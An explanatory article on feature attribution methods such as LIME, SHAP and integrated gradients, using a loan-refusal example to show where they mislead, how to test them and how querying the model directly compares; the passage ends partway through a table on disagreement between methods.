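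Ranking by density favours small, concentrated areas. A 50-pixel region with a total score of 0.10 (0.002 per pixel) ranks above a 400-pixel region with a total of 0.20 (0.0005 per pixel), so the highlighted area is not always the one that contributed most. Any error in the pixel scores also carries over, and is harder to notice once the pixels are grouped into a neat shape.

### LIME

LIME builds its simple model of one input's neighbourhood in four steps:

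1. Make many altered copies of the input. For text, a copy leaves out some of the words. For an image, it replaces some patches with the average of the pixels around them.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using those weights. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In the notation of Lundberg and Lee, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

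Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

over the altered copies z, where π(z) is the weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The penalty can reduce most of the coefficients to zero, which is useful for a long document because the reader gets a short list of words. According to IBM's *Explaining transactions*, its service typically uses 5,000 copies.

LIME resembles Kernel SHAP, but it uses different weights and doesn't force the formula to match the model when all or none of the features are replaced. In the two-feature lender example, suppose a copy's weight halves each time one of the applicant's features is replaced, and there is no penalty. The best fit then gives income 0.33 and debt 0.23, which add up to about 0.57, although the model's output rose by only 0.50. This mismatch isn't an error, because LIME doesn't require completeness.

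The size of the neighbourhood matters more. A model might give a risk of 10% to anyone whose debts are at most 40% of their income, and 30% to everyone else. If an applicant's debts are at 50% and the copies range from 45% to 55%, every copy gets a risk of 30% and debt scores zero. If the copies range evenly from 20% to 80% and all count equally, the fitted line rises by about 0.4 percentage points of risk for each percentage point of debt. An analyst could publish either result as the LIME explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues object more generally that nothing guarantees that the copies reach beyond the flat part of the function.

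### Which method suits which model

| Model | Method to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or scorecard | Weight times distance from the average | Exact for independent features, and easy to check by hand |
| Decision trees | Tree SHAP | Exact and fast |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | The cost hardly depends on the number of features |
| Neural network for everyday photographs | XRAI | People can read regions more easily than pixels |
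| Any model available only through its outputs | Kernel SHAP or sampled Shapley | Neither needs gradients or access to the model's structure |
| Long text, when a short list of words is enough | LIME | The penalty removes most words from the list |

Integrated gradients is preferable for images mainly because it takes less computation. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so sampled Shapley needs about 10,000 runs of the network for each random order. Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 calls for the whole attribution. Treating patches as features would make sampled Shapley practical, but someone then has to decide how to divide the image.

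### Filling in absent features

Most models can't run with a feature missing, so a program has to substitute a value for it. The choice of value matters when features are correlated, as they nearly always are in financial data.

The *interventional* approach takes the replacement from the baseline, whatever the applicant's other values are. The *conditional* approach uses only replacements that are plausible given the features that remain. Suppose the bank's file contains both annual salary and monthly salary, which is always one-twelfth of the annual figure, and the model uses only the annual figure. If an applicant's salary lowers her risk by 6 points compared with the average, the interventional scores are −6 for annual salary and 0 for monthly salary. The conditional scores are −3 for each, because each figure can be calculated from the other, so half of the credit goes to a feature that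 the model never uses.

The interventional approach has a different weakness. If the model did use both figures, the program would run it on applicants who earn £60,000 a year and £1,500 a month. The training data contained nobody like that, so the model's output could be almost anything, but the program would still include it in the average.

Researchers disagree about which approach is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional approach for almost all uses, because the conditional approach confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional approach for risk management, because the interventional approach relies on impossible applicants. Much of this disagreement arises because people want to answer different questions. Interventional attributions suit an engineer who wants to know which features a model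 used, since they always give an unused feature zero. Someone studying which information goes along with a high score may prefer conditional attributions.

Scores labelled "SHAP values" may be conditional or interventional. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but then assume that features are independent to make the calculation practical, which leads to interventional scores. Tree SHAP can produce either kind. The Shapley value uses every combination of features, which prevents both features in a correlated pair from scoring zero when dropping just one barely changes the prediction. AWS therefore presents it as the answer to correlated features, but it doesn't determine which values should replace the features left out.

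A practical remedy is to group features that carry the same information and replace them together. Treated as a single feature, salary scores −6 under both approaches. However, a group's score doesn't show which of its features the model used.

### Errors from too few samples or steps

Sampled Shapley scores change from run to run because the program draws the feature orders at random. In the two-feature example, income contributes 0.20 when it goes first and 0.40 when it goes second. If a program draws three orders and income goes first in two of them, it will report 0.27 for income and 0.23 for debt, instead of the exact values of 0.30 and 0.20. The next run might produce 0.33 and 0.17.

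Both results add up to exactly 0.50 because the contributions within any one order always do. Kernel SHAP's scores also add up to the correct total, however few sets it samples, because the regression forces them to. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are accurate. Lundberg and Lee describe an older version that samples separately for each feature, and its total can be wrong too. A better check is to run the calculation several times with different random seeds and see how much each score changes. Using the same seed every time makes the runs agree but doesn't make them more accurate.

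The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In this example, the typical error in income's score is 0.02 with 25 orders and 0.01 with 100, so halving the error takes four times as much computing.

Integrated gradients has the opposite symptom. It involves no randomness in its basic form, so a second run repeats the first one's error exactly, but the scores fail to add up. With evenly spaced points, the multiplication example at (3, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0) gives these results:

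| Steps | Score for each feature | Total (should be 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| 20 | 3.15 | 6.30 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 6.06 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the difference in outputs, and adding steps if they don't match. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of that difference, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model whose output changed less smoothly. Google's service allows at most 100 steps and suggests 50. It spaces the points by a more efficient rule (Gaussian quadrature), so its step counts aren't directly comparable with theirs.

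An error of 5% may be too large. For the bank's 18 points, that is 0.9 points, nearly the size of the score for income (−1).

If extra steps don't close the gap, the scores may be on a different scale. Many classifiers calculate log-odds internally and convert them to a probability at the end, and a library may explain the log-odds. If an applicant has a 26% risk and the single baseline applicant has an 8% risk, the scores add up to about 1.4 in log-odds instead of 18 percentage points. The calculation is correct, but a loan officer who reads 1.4 as percentage points will think the two applicants have almost the same risk.

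### From single scores to a global ranking

When a bank combines attributions over a dataset, a plain average can hide an important feature. If postcode adds 12 points to the scores of half the applicants and subtracts 12 from the rest, its average attribution is zero. Analysts therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives postcode an average of 12 points but doesn't show whom it helps or harms.

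Features that matter a lot to a few people also rank low. Suppose a past bankruptcy adds 30 points to the scores of the 2% of applicants who have one, and nothing to anyone else's. The average size of its attribution is 0.6 points, so it ranks below a feature that changes every applicant's score by one point. A bank that reads only the ranking could tell an applicant with a past bankruptcy that it hardly affected their score. Plotting every applicant's attribution for each feature makes such cases visible.

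The ranking also depends on which applicants' scores are used to calculate it. When the price-comparison website brings the bank many applicants with short address histories, years at the current address may move up the ranking even though the model is the same. A ranking based on last year's applicants is therefore only a rough guide to what will most affect next year's decisions, and the bank should recalculate it when its mix of applicants changes.

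Google Cloud suggests using attributions to find less important features and remove them, but Sarpong and Commey point to counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, which show that the properties of the Shapley value don't by themselves make it suitable for selecting features. One reason is that an ordinary attribution measures how far a feature moves the output, not how much it improves accuracy. Another is that two features with the same information can share the credit, as the two salary figures did, so that both look dispensable even though the model needs one of them. Before dropping a feature, a team should retrain the model without it and compare the two versions' accuracy on new data.

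## Why an attribution does not show how the model responds to change

An attribution compares a refused applicant with a baseline, but she usually wants to compare her file today with her file after some change she could make. A bank can calculate the first comparison exactly without knowing the result of the second, even if its model has only one feature.

### Three models with one feature

Suppose a model has a single feature, t, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. There is nothing to divide, so any complete method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, gives t the whole difference between the output at 1 and the output at 0. Here are three models the method might be explaining:

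| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Output at 1.1 | Change from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) = t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| g(t) = 3t − 2t² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 | −0.12 |
| h(t) = 10t(1 − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The models f and g have the same attribution, but a small increase in t raises the output of f and lowers the output of g. The output of h changes most, but its attribution is zero. Between 0 and 1, h climbs to 2.5 and comes back down, and comparing only its values at 0 and 1 does not show this rise and fall.

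More samples or integration steps wouldn't help, because these attributions are already exact.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) proves that the same problem affects models with many features. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. So if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, SHAP and integrated gradients score each feature by its function's value at the input, minus that function's average over the baseline.

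The theorem treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. Someone sees the attribution and must decide which of two statements about the model is true. In the bank's case, the applicant's debts are 50% of her income, and the statements might be:

- Cutting her debts to 45% of her income would lower her risk score.
- Cutting her debts to 45% of her income would raise her risk score.

The reader can use any rule, including one that involves chance, to get from the attribution to an answer. The rule's *sensitivity* is its probability of answering "raise" when the correct answer is "raise", and its *specificity* is its probability of answering "lower" when the correct answer is "lower". Both are worst-case figures over all the models the bank might be using. Somebody who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each. A biased coin might give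 0.9 and 0.1, but the total is always 1. The theorem is that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a total above 1, which is what "no better than random guessing" means here.

The proof depends on two assumptions. First, the class of possible models must include some that behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must include cases outside the region the question is about.

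A small version of the proof uses two models that produce the same attribution. Suppose debt contributes to the risk score separately from the other inputs, and no one in the baseline had debts above 40% of their income. The contribution follows a straight line between the values in this table.

| Debt as a share of income | Contribution in model A | Contribution in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or less | 4 points | 4 points |
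| 45% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 50% (the applicant) | 9 points | 9 points |

In both models, debt gets an attribution of 9 − 4 = +5. If the models treat every other feature alike, her score of 26% and all her other attributions are also the same in both. But cutting her debts to 45% would lower her score to 25% in model A and raise it to 27% in model B.

A rule that uses only the attribution has the same information for both models, so it gives the answer "raise" with the same probability, p. "Raise" is right for model B and wrong for model A, so the rule is correct with probability p for B and 1 − p for A. These add up to 1, so the worst-case figures can't add up to more than 1. The general proof also starts with two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant. It keeps that behaviour fixed and adjusts both models around the baseline cases until their attributions match.

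A larger cut in her debts, to the baseline of 40%, would bring her score to 21% in both models. In this example, the +5 therefore has some predictive value for a cut all the way to the baseline, but none for a smaller cut.

The bank could avoid the second assumption by using her own file, with debts changed to 45%, as the baseline. The attribution would then be +1 in model A and −1 in model B, which answers her question exactly. But to calculate it, the bank would have to run the model on the altered file, and the output of that run would answer her question without an attribution.

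### What happens with trained models

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about models that companies actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues give two further kinds of evidence. One is an average-case result, in which the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for models drawn at random in a particular way. This is less pessimistic than the main theorem, since the sign could still be right in most cases. However, a bank's model isn't drawn at random, so that rate may not apply to it.

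Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets to test how well attributions identified which changes would improve an outcome and which features a model was ignoring. They plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the decision threshold varied. The curves for SHAP and integrated gradients were often close to the diagonal line that random guessing produces. The failures therefore also occur in models that weren't built to cause them. The results depend on the tasks and sizes of change the experimenters chose, so a bank can't take its own error rate from them.

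### Advice to a refused applicant

Lending is where people most often use attributions as advice. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) describes how US lenders typically explain refusals to applicants. They score the features with a method such as SHAP or LIME and list the highest-scoring ones. The paper tests whether an applicant could use such a list.

Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public lending datasets and listed up to four reasons for each refusal. They call a feature *responsive* if changing it alone, within realistic limits, could get the person approved. Age is never responsive, because nobody can choose to change it. This table covers two types of model, logistic regression and XGBoost (a program that combines decision trees). The first column of figures shows the best result that any list of single features could achieve.

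| Dataset and model | Refused people with at least one responsive feature | Refused people whose LIME reasons included one | Refused people whose SHAP reasons included one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit, logistic regression | 41.0% | 7.3% | 22.7% |
| Home-equity credit, XGBoost | 25.3% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| German credit, XGBoost | 68.2% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
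| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4% | 34.5% | 53.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 76.0% | 58.2% | 56.7% |

The impossibility theorem can't explain all of this. Logistic regression is a linear model with a conversion to probability at the end, so increasing a given feature always moves the score in the same direction, and the poor results for logistic regression must have other causes. One is that SHAP and LIME don't take into account which features people can change, and in the German data only 9 of the 36 were changeable. Another is that a feature can contribute a lot to a refusal even when no permitted change to it is large enough to reverse the decision.

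Removing the unchangeable features from the lists helped, but not enough. For logistic regression on the German data, it raised the share of SHAP lists with a responsive feature from zero to 34.9%, less than half of the highest share possible.

Under logistic regression on the home-equity data, 22.2% of the refused applicants would have been refused whatever they changed, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two features together. Any list of reasons would be poor advice for the first group, and the second group would need to know which changes to combine.

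Even when a letter names a responsive feature, it can mislead the applicant if it leaves out the direction and amount of the change needed. Cheon and colleagues found an applicant using 99% of her available credit whom the XGBoost model would have approved at 66% or below about 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get the loan by changing his income alone only if it fell by at least $581. A letter that gave income as a reason would almost certainly lead him to try to raise it. Fewer than 7% of the lists from SHAP and LIME for this model included a responsive feature that led to approval at every value past some threshold and had to move in the direction most people would expect.

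A counterfactual explanation gives the direction and amount of a specific change that would reverse the decision, but not how long that advice stays valid. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that tells a 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, so she will be 34 when she reapplies, and her income may have changed too. She is assuming that $14,000 will still be enough at 34 and that saving more won't count against her. With a complex model, both assumptions may be false.

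The paper's remedy is to attach the conditions to the advice. In its example, an applicant assessed by a decision tree trained on German credit data receives a card with advice to raise her savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any higher amount will also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, her housing and other credit make no difference, and a change in her job or number of dependants might alter the decision. Such limits are easy to find in a small decision tree because they are written into each branch. For a neural network, the bank would have to search for them, and might find that anything more than a tiny change would invalidate the advice. In that case, it probably shouldn't send the advice.

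### Features a model should ignore

A developer may instead want to check that a model does not respond to a feature, such as the day of the week on which each person in the bank's data applied. The theorem applies here too. The model may respond strongly to a feature whose attribution is zero, as h did. A feature may also have a large attribution even though changing it near this input has no effect. For example, the function from the previous section rises until x = 1 and then stays level. At x = 2, x gets the full attribution of 1, although moving x to 1.5 or 3 would not change the output.

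*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects cases in which SHAP gives a score of zero to the only feature that matters to a prediction, meaning that fixing that feature is enough to keep the prediction the same. The paper extends these cases to a regression model whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, so sudden jumps in the output aren't the cause.

The best reply comes from *InstaSHAP* (2025), which stresses that a score of zero at one input applies only to that input. A feature that the model never uses scores zero at every input, so the developer should look at the scores for many applicants. An accurate nonzero interventional score for any of them shows that the model uses the day of the week somewhere. This test is useful, but it doesn't show what the model would output for a particular applicant on a different day. The developer can find that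 out by running the model six more times, once for each of the other days.

Knowing that a model uses a feature doesn't tell a developer whether the model should use it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews findings that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help the model interpret another feature. Suppose a model detects fever from a forehead thermometer that reads high in warm rooms. Room temperature isn't associated with illness, but a good model will use it to correct the reading. A developer who sees the attribution to room temperature and removes that feature as irrelevant will make the model worse.

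### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem doesn't cover linear models, because their slope can't change. In the previous section's linear example, an applicant with two missed payments, against an average of 0.5, got an attribution of 4.5. Anyone who knows the average can divide 4.5 by the difference of 1.5 to find that each missed payment adds 3 points, and then predict the effect of any change in their number. Clearing both missed payments would lower her score by 6 points, so even here the attribution isn't the effect of the change. The calculation fails for an applicant who has exactly the average value, because the attribution is then zero whatever the weight.

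Some lenders train models under constraints, such as a rule that more debt can never lower the risk score. That rule would make Model B impossible. It would fix the direction of the effect before anyone calculated an attribution, but the size would remain unknown.

Gradients do show which way the output moves when the input changes very slightly. At t = 1, the gradients of f, g and h are 1, −1 and −10, so a very small increase in t raises f and lowers g and h. Gradients are much less reliable for larger changes, such as a person paying off a third of their debts. At t = 0.5, the gradient of g is +1, which suggests that increasing t will raise the output. But the output is 1.0 at both t = 0.5 and t = 1, and falls to 0.88 at t = 1.1.

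Defenders of SHAP can fairly reply that it correctly divides the gap between an output and its baseline, which is all it is meant to do. The theorem doesn't show an error in that division. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* calls the demand for flawless methods "explainability perfectionism". It accepts many of the criticisms, mostly as a guide for research, but objects to the idea that a method must be perfected before anyone relies on it. This position is reasonable for a developer who uses SHAP to look for bugs and then checks the results, but it's harder to accept when a letter gives an applicant an explanation they can't check.

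*InstaSHAP* offers a more technical defence, which is that people should treat Shapley values as functions over many inputs. For the one-feature model g, an analyst could calculate the attribution at many values of t and plot the results. Because the output at the baseline is 0, the plot would be the curve 3t − 2t², and it would show that the output peaks at t = 0.75 and is falling by t = 1. For any *additive* model, which sums a separate function for each feature, the plot for each feature likewise has exactly the shape of the model's response to that feature.

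The defence weakens when features interact, because the Shapley value splits a joint effect equally among the features involved. For example, if a model multiplies two features and the baseline is (0, 0), the output at (3, 2) is 6 and each feature scores 3. Raising the first feature to 4 raises the output by 2, to 8, but raises that feature's score by only 1, to 4. The second feature's score also rises by 1, even though its value hasn't changed.

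Using a heart-disease model, Günther and colleagues plotted age's SHAP values for one patient and the 50 most similar patients. The values rose with age, but when the researchers increased the patient's age and left everything else alone, the predicted risk fell. A doctor would naturally conclude from the plot that the risk would rise. The SHAP values of other features can also depend on age, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

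Their 2026 paper also gives a condition under which such a plot is safe to use. It depends on how much each feature's SHAP value varies, within a group of similar people, among those who have the same value of that feature. If this variance is at most ε for every one of d features, some additive model matches the original within the group with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. If each SHAP value typically varies by 0.2 percentage points, then ε = 0.04. With the bank's five features, the mean squared error is then at most 1, so the typical error is at most one point. When the cut-off is 20%, that may be accurate enough for an applicant at 26%, but it is not accurate enough for one at 20.4%. The guarantee quickly becomes too weak to use as the number of features grows. With the 43 features in the home-equity data, the same variation allows a typical error of 8.6 points.

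The researchers also suggest drawing an envelope around the plot. They change the feature for every person in the group, run the model, and record the largest and smallest changes in output. The plot is a fair guide to how the model responds only if the envelope is narrow. This is a good check, but its evidence about change comes from running the model on altered inputs, not from SHAP.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, by Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), extends the negative result by testing whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. It counts an explanation as informative only if the models consistent with it form a less complex class than the models that were possible without it. A class is more complex if its functions can fit random noise better. By this standard, SHAP is informative about shallow decision trees but not about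 decision trees in general. Gradients are informative if the model's slope and curvature are small, and counterfactuals are informative if its output can't change too fast.

The paper concludes that local explanations of complex models provide no tangible information. This goes further than its own definition supports, because an attribution can rule out many possible models without making the remaining class any less complex. More usefully, the paper finds that a provider can make an explanation informative by also showing that it holds throughout a stated region around the input, and a buyer could reasonably ask for this evidence.

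*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint by independent researchers, describes a different limit, which arises when features carry nearly the same information. If a company retrains a model on the same data with a different random seed, the new model may rely on a different one of these features, and the ranking can flip. The preprint argues that no ranking from a single model can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. The researchers have checked the proofs by computer, which supports the reasoning from premises to conclusion but can't show that a particular bank's features are similar enough for the result to apply. The preprint uses theterm "a coin flip" for a report that names income as the main reason for a refusal, but that would be true only if another feature could almost replace income in the model. A bank can test this by retraining its model a few times and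 comparing the rankings.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend something simpler, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on inputs that answer it. There are four steps:

1. State the change and the outcome of interest.
2. List or sample the inputs that fit the description.
3. Run the model on all of them.
4. Report the share with each outcome, and how the inputs were chosen.

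The applicant, who has a score of 26% and debts at 50% of her income, asks whether reducing her debts would get her the loan. The bank can run the model at every whole percentage from 49 down to 0, which takes 50 runs and no sampling. If the model behaves like model B, her score would be 27% with debts at 45% of her income, and 21% with debts at 40% or less. The bank could then tell her that no reduction in debt will get her under the 20% cut-off unless something else changes too. The attribution of +5 couldn't have established that, and might well have encouraged her to reduce her debts to get the loan.

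Sampling is necessary when several inputs change together. Suppose she asks about her chances if she reapplies in a year with debts at 30% of her income. By then she will have been at her address for a year longer, her income may have changed, and her older missed payments may have dropped off the record. The bank can generate many plausible versions of her file, based on how past customers' files changed over a year, and run the model on each. If the model approves 350 of 500 versions, her estimated chance of approval is 70%.

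The number of runs determines how precise the answer is. This table gives 95% limits, first for a result of 70% and then for a result in which no version gets approval.

| Model runs | Margin of error around 70% | Highest plausible share if none succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | 3.0% |
| 500 | ±4.0 points | 0.6% |
| 2,000 | ±2.0 points | 0.15% |
| 20,000 | ±0.6 points | 0.015% |

Cheon and colleagues used 500 samples per feature so that, if none of the sampled changes led to approval, they could be 99% confident that at most 1% of all permitted changes would. Even so, if only 0.5% of the permitted changes lead to approval, 500 samples will miss all of them about 8% of the time.

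Estimating the share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs of the model, according to a standard bound that holds whatever the true share is. An example in Bilodeau and colleagues' paper requires roughly 20,000. At a thousand predictions a second, 20,000 runs take 20 seconds. Exact Shapley values for five features, with 1,000 past applicants as the baseline, take about 31,000 runs, so for a model this small, estimating the share directly takes no more computation than the attribution.

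The margins in the table cover only sampling error, not error from a poor choice of what to sample. That choice matters as much here as the choice of baseline does for an attribution. If the bank draws its changes in income from customers who kept their jobs, the 70% will be too optimistic for a customer who might lose her job. Sampling can also produce impossible files, so Cheon and colleagues write down rules before they sample, for example that a longer account history must come with a higher age, and discard any file that breaks them.

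Direct querying also shows only the effects of the changes the bank tests. The bank can test every feature and every pair when there are five features, but with several hundred it needs a way to decide where to start. Attributions can help it choose, as long as it tests the chosen features before telling anyone to change them.

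## How to test an explanation before relying on it

An attribution can help a bank find changes worth testing, but only if the scores depend on the bank's model and the people who read them learn something about it. Engineers can check whether the scores depend on the model in a few days, using some computing. Finding out whether readers learn anything requires an experiment with people, which takes longer, so it makes sense to run one only on explanations that have passed the engineers' tests.

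### Randomise the model

Judging explanations of image classifiers by eye can mislead, though researchers used to rely largely on this method. The explanations were *saliency maps*, pictures that highlight the pixels with the highest scores, and a map seemed right if it highlighted the bird in a photograph of a bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed the problem using an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture without a trained model. The detector's output closely resembled some of the maps.

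Their alternative was to destroy what the model had learned and see whether the explanation changed. They did this in two ways:

- Replace the network's trained weights (its internal settings) with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and recompute the map after each layer.
- Shuffle the labels on the training images, train a new network on them, and compare its maps with the original network's. The new network memorises the shuffled labels but can only guess on images it has not seen.

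A map that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. Randomising the weights gave these results:

| Method | Effect on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM (gradients at a late layer, which give a coarse map of regions) | Changed substantially |
| Guided backpropagation (gradients with the negative values removed on the way back through the network) | Hardly changed |
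| Guided GradCAM (GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation) | Hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient times input | The signs changed, but the outline of the object remained |

The last row matters to anyone who has used integrated gradients through a cloud service. Pixels that match the baseline always score zero, so with a black baseline, the map shows the shape of a white digit on a black background even when the network is useless.

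The result of the test can also depend on how the team measures change. The refused applicant's scores were +12 for postcode, +5 for debt, +2 for missed payments, 0 for years at her address and −1 for income. Suppose randomisation changed the +12 to −12 and left the other scores unchanged. If the team ranks the features by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, the order stays the same and the rank correlation is 1. If it ranks them by signed score, postcode drops from first to last and the correlation is 0. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar difference between the two measures for integrated gradients on photographs. A team should choose its measure before running the test, and use signed scores if readers will see whether each score is positive or negative.

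Later researchers tried to build methods that pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient times input and other methods so that the outline disappears when the model has learned nothing. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the original methods as having fully passed.

Passing the test doesn't prove much. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it the bare minimum for any explanation method, which seems right, because a method that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the test and infers from a low similarity that its maps highlight what the model sees, but a low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

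The test also works on tabular data. A model made of decision trees has no layers to randomise, but the bank can shuffle the "repaid" and "defaulted" labels and retrain. Exact SHAP values should pass easily, since they add up to a difference in the model's outputs, which will have changed. The bank should still run the test because it also checks the software around the method. A service that explained an out-of-date surrogate, or returned last month's stored scores, would give the model trained on shuffled labels the same attributions as the working one.

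### Plant a false cue

To check whether an explanation identifies the right features, an engineer needs a model that is already known to rely on particular features. Randomisation can't show whether the explanation has identified the right ones.

Google came across such a model by accident. Andrew Moore told The Register that the model, which read chest X-rays, had performed much better than his colleagues thought possible. They used the company's attribution tools to examine its positive diagnoses of lung cancer. In many of the positive training images, a physician had lightly marked where they thought the tumour was. The model was using those marks, so Google pulled the launch.

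This is a success for attribution if it happened as Moore described, but he was promoting the tools at the time and the article gives no figures. The case also doesn't show how often the same tools miss a false cue, because missed flaws go unreported.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measured this by planting cues in training images. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate age from bone development), X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of only one class.

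They then confirmed that the model had learned to rely on the cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model had put in other classes, added the cue, and measured what share moved into the cue's class. If more than 85% moved, they concluded that the model relied on the cue. They also trained models that did not rely on the cue, and for these fewer than 10% moved.

The ideal map for a model that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. This table shows how similar the actual maps were to that ideal, where 1 means identical. The first figure in each pair is for the model that relied on the tag, and the second is for a sound model given tagged images.

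| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first figures are high because the methods did highlight the tag when the model used it. The second figures are nearly as high, and for gradients on the dog photographs the second is higher, so a highlighted tag does not reliably show that the model was using it. Guided backpropagation has the best first figures in the table even though it failed the randomisation test, which is a good reason to run both tests.

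None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it. That is worrying because many false cues have no clear location in a picture. The paper mentions an earlier hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may not leave a mark for a map to highlight.

The problem is harder when the user doesn't suspect a cue and looks only at ordinary images without one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps that the defective and sound models produced for such images, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. Their figures don't clearly support this, because for three of the four methods the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or close to it on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and a difference between maps would not necessarily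 reveal the defect.

The researchers' experiment with 200 people is better evidence on this point. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. These are the median ratings for the defective model:

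| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| The training images that most influenced the prediction | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (scores for how much the model relies on concepts that the user names) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made participants more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a launch. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. TCAV tests only the concepts someone thinks of, so it can't reveal a cue that nobody suspects. Participants who saw influential training images also gave a sound model a median rating of 3, so the images did not help them tell a good model from a bad one.

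Google's engineers were in a better position than most of these participants. Their model performed suspiciously well, which gave them a reason to look closely that they wouldn't have had if it had performed about as well as expected. The physicians' marks were also visible and appeared in the images the engineers chose to examine. The engineers apparently didn't know what they would find, so attribution did more than confirm a guess.

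The 2022 finding also has a critic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure, which can compare all types of explanation when the user doesn't know the cue, and argues that some methods may find such cues after all. A team should therefore test its own method on its own kind of data. In the loan case, the bank could do it like this:

1. Add a meaningless processing code to a copy of the training data, and set it to 1 for everyone who defaulted and 0 for everyone else.
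2. Train a model on this copy. Switch the code from 0 to 1 on applications that the model accepts, and check that it now refuses nearly all of them.
3. Compute attributions for applications with a code of 1. The code should have the highest score.
4. Train another model on data with random codes and repeat the attributions. The code should now score close to zero.
5. Show the first model's attributions to a colleague who doesn't know about the code, and ask what is wrong with the model.

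This version is easy, because an odd code stands out in a list of five or six features. The bank can make it harder by rounding every defaulter's income to the nearest £100 and leaving the other incomes exact. A model that learned to detect round numbers would produce large attributions for income, which looks like a sensible reason to refuse a loan. The colleague would probably miss the rounding, as the participants missed the tag.

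A developer can also deliberately build a model to produce misleading attributions, so a buyer who doesn't trust the developer should not rely on attributions alone.

### Compare two methods

Many data scientists check an explanation by running a second method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

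Nearly all of them said that the raw scores from different methods aren't comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order, and with which signs. The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Suppose that SHAP gives our applicant the scores above, and LIME gives +7 for debt, +6 for postcode, +3 for income, +1 for missed payments and 0 for years at her address. The measures then come out as follows:

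| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three features that are in both lists | 0.67 |
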